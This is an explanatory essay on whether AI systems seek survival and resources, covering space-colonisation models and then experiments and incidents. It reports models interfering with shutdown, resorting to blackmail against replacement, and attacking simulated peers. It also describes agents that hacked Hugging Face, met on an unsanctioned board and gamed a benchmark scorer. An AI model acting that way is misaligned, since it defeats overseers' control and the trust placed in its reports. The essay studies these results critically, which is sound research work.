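An agent's descendants could become rivals too. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier, including how long they stay at each stop and how many new ships they send out. Suppose one group puts 1% of its energy into new probes and the rest into its goal, while another puts half into probes and advances 1% faster. By the time the faster group has travelled 10,000 light-years, it is about 100 light-years ahead, and the slower group finds only stars that the other has already used. Colonists who use more resources for speed come to dominate the frontier, even if very few started out with that plan.

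According to *Space races*, this result depends on short journeys and many generations, which give selection time to work. Colonization by long-range probes needs few generations and limited resources. In Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. A superintelligence whose copies all kept its goal would have no reason to race against itself. If some copies came to care only about expanding, the others might have to use up resources too in order to keep up.

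A head start doesn't protect an agent against a faster competitor for long. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light with a one-year lead stays ahead of a probe travelling at 81% for only about 65 light-years. Andrew Kennedy's "wait calculation" (2006) shows that if ships keep getting faster at a steady rate, one departure date gives the earliest arrival. Later ships overtake any ship that leaves before that date, and waiting past it for better engines delays arrival.

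Suppose the destination is ten light-years away, ships can travel at 1% of the speed of light today, and their speed grows by 1% a year. A ship that leaves now arrives in 1,000 years. The total time until arrival is

t + 1,000e^(−0.01t),

where t is the number of years the agent waits before leaving. It is shortest when the journey itself has fallen to 100 years, which happens after about 230 years. That ship arrives 330 years from now, long before the one that leaves today.

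A perfectly patient agent with no rivals would hardly care about this difference, since the star will still be there in 1,000 years. It would care about which plan is more likely to succeed. If the risk of destruction is 0.1% a year both at home and in flight, a ship that leaves now has a 37% chance of arriving, and waiting for the faster ship raises that to 72%. If home is ten times as dangerous as the flight, leaving now is better. Since a probe takes few resources, the agent could also send a slow one now as insurance and a fast one later.

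### Holding resources for a colder universe

The agent may not want to use resources as soon as it has them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should expand first and then wait for the universe to cool. They call this waiting aestivation, after the sleep of some animals through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason we see no aliens.

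The argument rests on Landauer's limit, the physical result that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules. Here T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, not the loss to rivals as before. A computer can do most of its work without erasing anything, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and free up memory. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of erasures the agent can get from the same energy. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will have cooled to a minimum roughly 10³⁰ times lower, so the agent could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. Waiting beyond that point gains nothing, so the agent would not postpone forever, unlike the paperclip maker whose stock kept growing.

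The multiplier is enormous, but it takes a very long time to build up. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years, and the temperature will halve in the same time, so waiting raises the value of stored energy by only about 6 parts in 100 billion a year. If the agent expects to lose a larger share than this each year to accidents, decay or theft, it should use the energy now. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the energy each year is about 17 times too high to justify waiting. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to have reduced their risks to a minimum, but that minimum would have to be below about 6 in 100 billion a year. They also assume that a civilization can hold its territory against others.

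They suggest that even an impatient agent could wait this long, because it could pause itself and experience trillions of years as an instant. This would work for an agent that measures delay by its own experience, but the hazard continues while the agent is paused.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument for waiting. They point out that a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into the background radiation. Suppose the agent has two tanks of gas, one hot and one cold. It can run an engine between them and use the work to erase bits, moving the disorder from its memory into the colder tank, until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the tanks are from equilibrium, not on how cold the sky is, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

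Bennett and colleagues conclude that an agent has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up, because the universe today is full of things that are out of equilibrium, such as hot stars in cold space. The cooling of the universe gives the agent another reason to take control, since it could build containers out of otherwise useless matter, trap some of the background radiation inside them, and use this radiation to absorb its waste. The same reasoning applies to any activity that produces waste heat, including moving matter to make galaxy-scale art. They caution that both their model and the one they criticise leave out features of the real universe that could invalidate either conclusion.

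In both accounts, the agent takes control of matter long before it has used it all, so having small needs now doesn't mean it would leave most resources alone. But neither account makes it urgent to take control this century rather than next, because a century's delay loses only about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe.

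## Do present AI systems show any of this?

The agents in the last few sections know their goals, their hazard rates and the speed of their probes. Today's AI systems are very different. Experiments on them can show whether they already protect themselves, build up reserves or hurry as a means of completing a task that people have set, but not what a superintelligence would do.

Resistance to shutdown alone doesn't show this. If the chess robot resists only because it is trying to finish its game, it should stop resisting when the game is over. If it has learned to act like a person who fears death, it should resist after the game too. If it mistook the order to shut down for part of the game, it should comply with a clearer order. The most useful experiments change one of these conditions and keep the others the same.

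### Sooner or later?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the time preferences of language models by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model would value as much as $1,000 now. For example, a model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year gives a reward a year away half the weight of an immediate one.

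A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made about delayed rewards, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't show how patient a model is. Under the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt), where k is the monthly discount rate and t is the delay in months, a reward five years away keeps 25% of its weight if k is 5%, but only 3% if k is 50%. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used the same formula for earlier models, with delays of up to 50 years, and reports that all of them discounted the future more steeply than humans do.

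Some models may not have a stable time preference to measure. Mazeika and colleagues left models with inconsistent choices out of their main analysis. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum, about $25, $55 or $85, later. A consistent chooser should be more willing to wait when the extra money increases and less willing when the delay increases. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before they answer, did not show this pattern.

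Money is also an awkward measure of patience. A perfectly patient agent that can earn 5% interest should take $1,000 now over $1,040 in a year, because it could turn the $1,000 into $1,050. And the models never receive any money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends forced choices between two rewards because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. That makes the measurement cleaner, but an agent's decision to spend a month building a power station would depend on its planning as well as its preferences.

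The human-like shape of GPT-4o's curve may come from human text. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives an example in which a model chose 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but chose to wait when the earlier sum was 16 cents. When the researchers asked why, it mentioned that people balance time and value and often discount hyperbolically. A model's explanation of its choice may not be the real cause, but imitation is a simpler explanation than the one Sozou gave for humans, in which the chooser is uncertain about a hazard rate.

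### Do stated preferences predict action?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models follow their measured preferences when they answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Stated preferences therefore predict other answers fairly well, but answering a hypothetical question is very different from acting on a preference.

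Other tests in *Utility Engineering* are closer to instrumental convergence. In each of 20 small scenarios, two situations could lead to a good or a bad outcome, with different probabilities. If the first leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time, a model that values the situations as means to an outcome should prefer the first. More capable models fitted this pattern better. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, which suggests that the models were relying on how the world normally works.

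The researchers also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. The models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, which did not grow with model size. Most larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power, although some capable ones did not. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal preservation. But Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes. Finding out what models do requires experiments in which they can act.

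### Shutdown before the task is finished

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, run for the research organisation Palisade. The models worked through a set of simple problems on a computer. Partway through, they received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish.

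The rates varied greatly between models and between prompts. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite explicit instructions not to. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes how Palisade tried increasingly strong wording, up to an instruction that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request.

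Thorstad reads most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. He separates three claims: that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim. The third needs much more evidence, because a model that interferes with shutdown to finish some arithmetic might not do so if it understood that people would die.

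Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior better than self-preservation, as BlueDot recounts. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the model accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
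| Clear priority for shutdown over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task, without the clearer wording | 100% |

The DeepMind team counted anything except immediate acceptance of shutdown as non-compliance, including saving its work or handing in its answers early, so the model did not necessarily sabotage its shutdown in the 93% of runs outside the 7% in the first row. The clearer wording also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance in that test is probably below 0.3%. But the rate could be higher in a different test, and the DeepMind team found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs.

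Some of the resistance came from the artificial setting. In the condition where Gemini complied in 84% of runs, its reasoning in 89% of the non-compliant runs included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Similarly, an escape room player who is told that taking a key will end the game may reasonably assume that this is another puzzle.

The last row of the table is the most useful for deciding whether survival was a means to an end. The model always accepted shutdown when it had nothing left to do. This is evidence against a general wish to live, and one of Palisade's researchers agrees that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behavior. Such a drive is consistent with instrumental convergence, since Omohundro's chess robot also resists being unplugged only because it can't play chess afterward. The runs where the model was trying to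 finish its problems fit his argument well, but the runs where it was trying to solve a puzzle about shutdown provide little evidence either way.

Researchers still disagree about how easily people can control this behavior. If a model takes its goal from the user's instructions, the user can tell it that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task, and the DeepMind results suggest that this works. But the successful prompt named shutdown explicitly. A model with a long task could find many other unwanted ways to complete it, and people may not think to name them all in advance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which could help show whether the results hold outside a few artificial settings.

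### Survival without a task

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated world and gave them no goal. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Standing still used one unit of energy per step, moving used two, and finding an energy source added 50. An agent died when its energy ran out. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy.

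In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no energy source anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then told the agents, in one added sentence, that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

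The figures are consistent with only six trials per condition, in which case GPT-4o's attacks would have fallen from five to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's higher rate may reflect genuine survival instincts, because it attacked less when told it was playing a game. But role-play would explain the result just as well, since one sentence can change which role a model takes on.

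This experiment is also a poor test of the instrumental argument. There were no energy sources, so killing the other agent only delayed the attacker's death by a few steps, and the attacker had no task to complete in that time. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to the survival reasoning common in human writing. That seems the most plausible explanation, although the prompt also told the agents that they could kill each other for energy.

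In another test, the agents did have a task, which was to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps. Almost all of them complied when the route was safe. When they had to cross poison that would kill them "soon", the results split:

| Models | Compliance on the poisoned route |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% |

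Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override a task. However, even an agent that cared only about the treasure had a reason to turn back if it expected the poison to kill it before it got there. The three models that always complied were among the larger ones, so this test provides no evidence that self-preservation increases with model size.

The simulation shows only weak signs of stockpiling. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority built up much more first. They might have been saving energy or just continuing to collect it. GPT-4.1-mini agents largely stopped moving when they had plenty, while GPT-4o agents continued to explore. One agent in the paper's appendix did the opposite of grabbing resources early. It had 343 units and stayed where it was, although it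 could have used four to reach a source worth 50.

Researchers have also found models protecting themselves when no unfinished task could explain it. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where they discovered that a new system would replace them. Most resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared all their aims. Some doubted that the replacement shared their aims, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior came from a wish to survive, from faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion that the scenario was a test.

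Migliarini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge a software upgrade consistently when their role changes. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), each model judged the same upgrade twice, first as the system in use and then as its possible replacement. A model showed bias if it invented costs of switching in the first role but dismissed them in the second. The upgrade's merits can't explain the difference, because the upgrade is the same in both cases. Role-play still could, since a model may argue for whichever side it has to represent.

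Some models also protect other models, which University of California researchers call "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, notes that it often happens without any explicit incentive. An agent that values survival only as a means has no reason to save another system unless that system would help it reach its goal. The researchers suggest that models may have copied the human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would explain peer preservation better than instrumental reasoning does, unless the models expect to work toward the same goal.

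### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because the attack was real, it is better evidence of how AI systems act than any simulation. The fullest independent account of the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with a researcher from Redwood Research.

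OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. An agent had to exploit a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which proved it had succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

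The agents quickly found an unintended way to produce the right answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked. METR judges that this was the main motive for the attack. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

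| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. It relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the attack may not be typical of AI agents.

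This was straightforward instrumental acquisition. The agents took access and information that did not belong to them because they thought these would help them pass their tests. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something useful. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because credentials and computing access are useful for many purposes.

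Ambiguous instructions explain less here than in the shutdown experiments. In the samples METR checked, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded it was intended. Ethical doubts rarely stopped them, although one agent refused to take part. A reader of a Planned Obsolescence essay about the attack suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do it. That fits most of the evidence, but some agents also worked on problems that could only benefit others. This might be another case of imitation, or a result of training, since one researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

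The agents did not simply try to keep running. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash or end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and so had little to lose. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then agreed because it believed it would fail its own task anyway. Another cancelled a risky experiment on itself after estimating that the experiment had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its task and less than a 5% chance of helping. These choices make sense if survival is valuable only for what an agent can still achieve.

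The agent that started the main message board also passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent carried on the work when the first could not, much as Bostrom expected of software agents that care more about their goals than about any particular copy of themselves.

The attack is still not evidence of hoarding against future disruption. The agents took some precautions, such as backing up their notes, but they did this because their virtual machines kept resetting, which was a danger they already knew about. They sought access mostly for tests they were taking at the time, and many dropped other work to join the attack because it suddenly looked promising. METR's list of motives includes nothing about holding resources in case something unforeseen went wrong.

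A direct test of hoarding would give agents a long task and let them take spare computing power before they needed it. Researchers could vary the chance that it would become unavailable later, without telling the agents what might cause this. If the agents took more when that chance was higher, but not when the loss would come only after the task ended, they would be seizing resources early as a means to the task.
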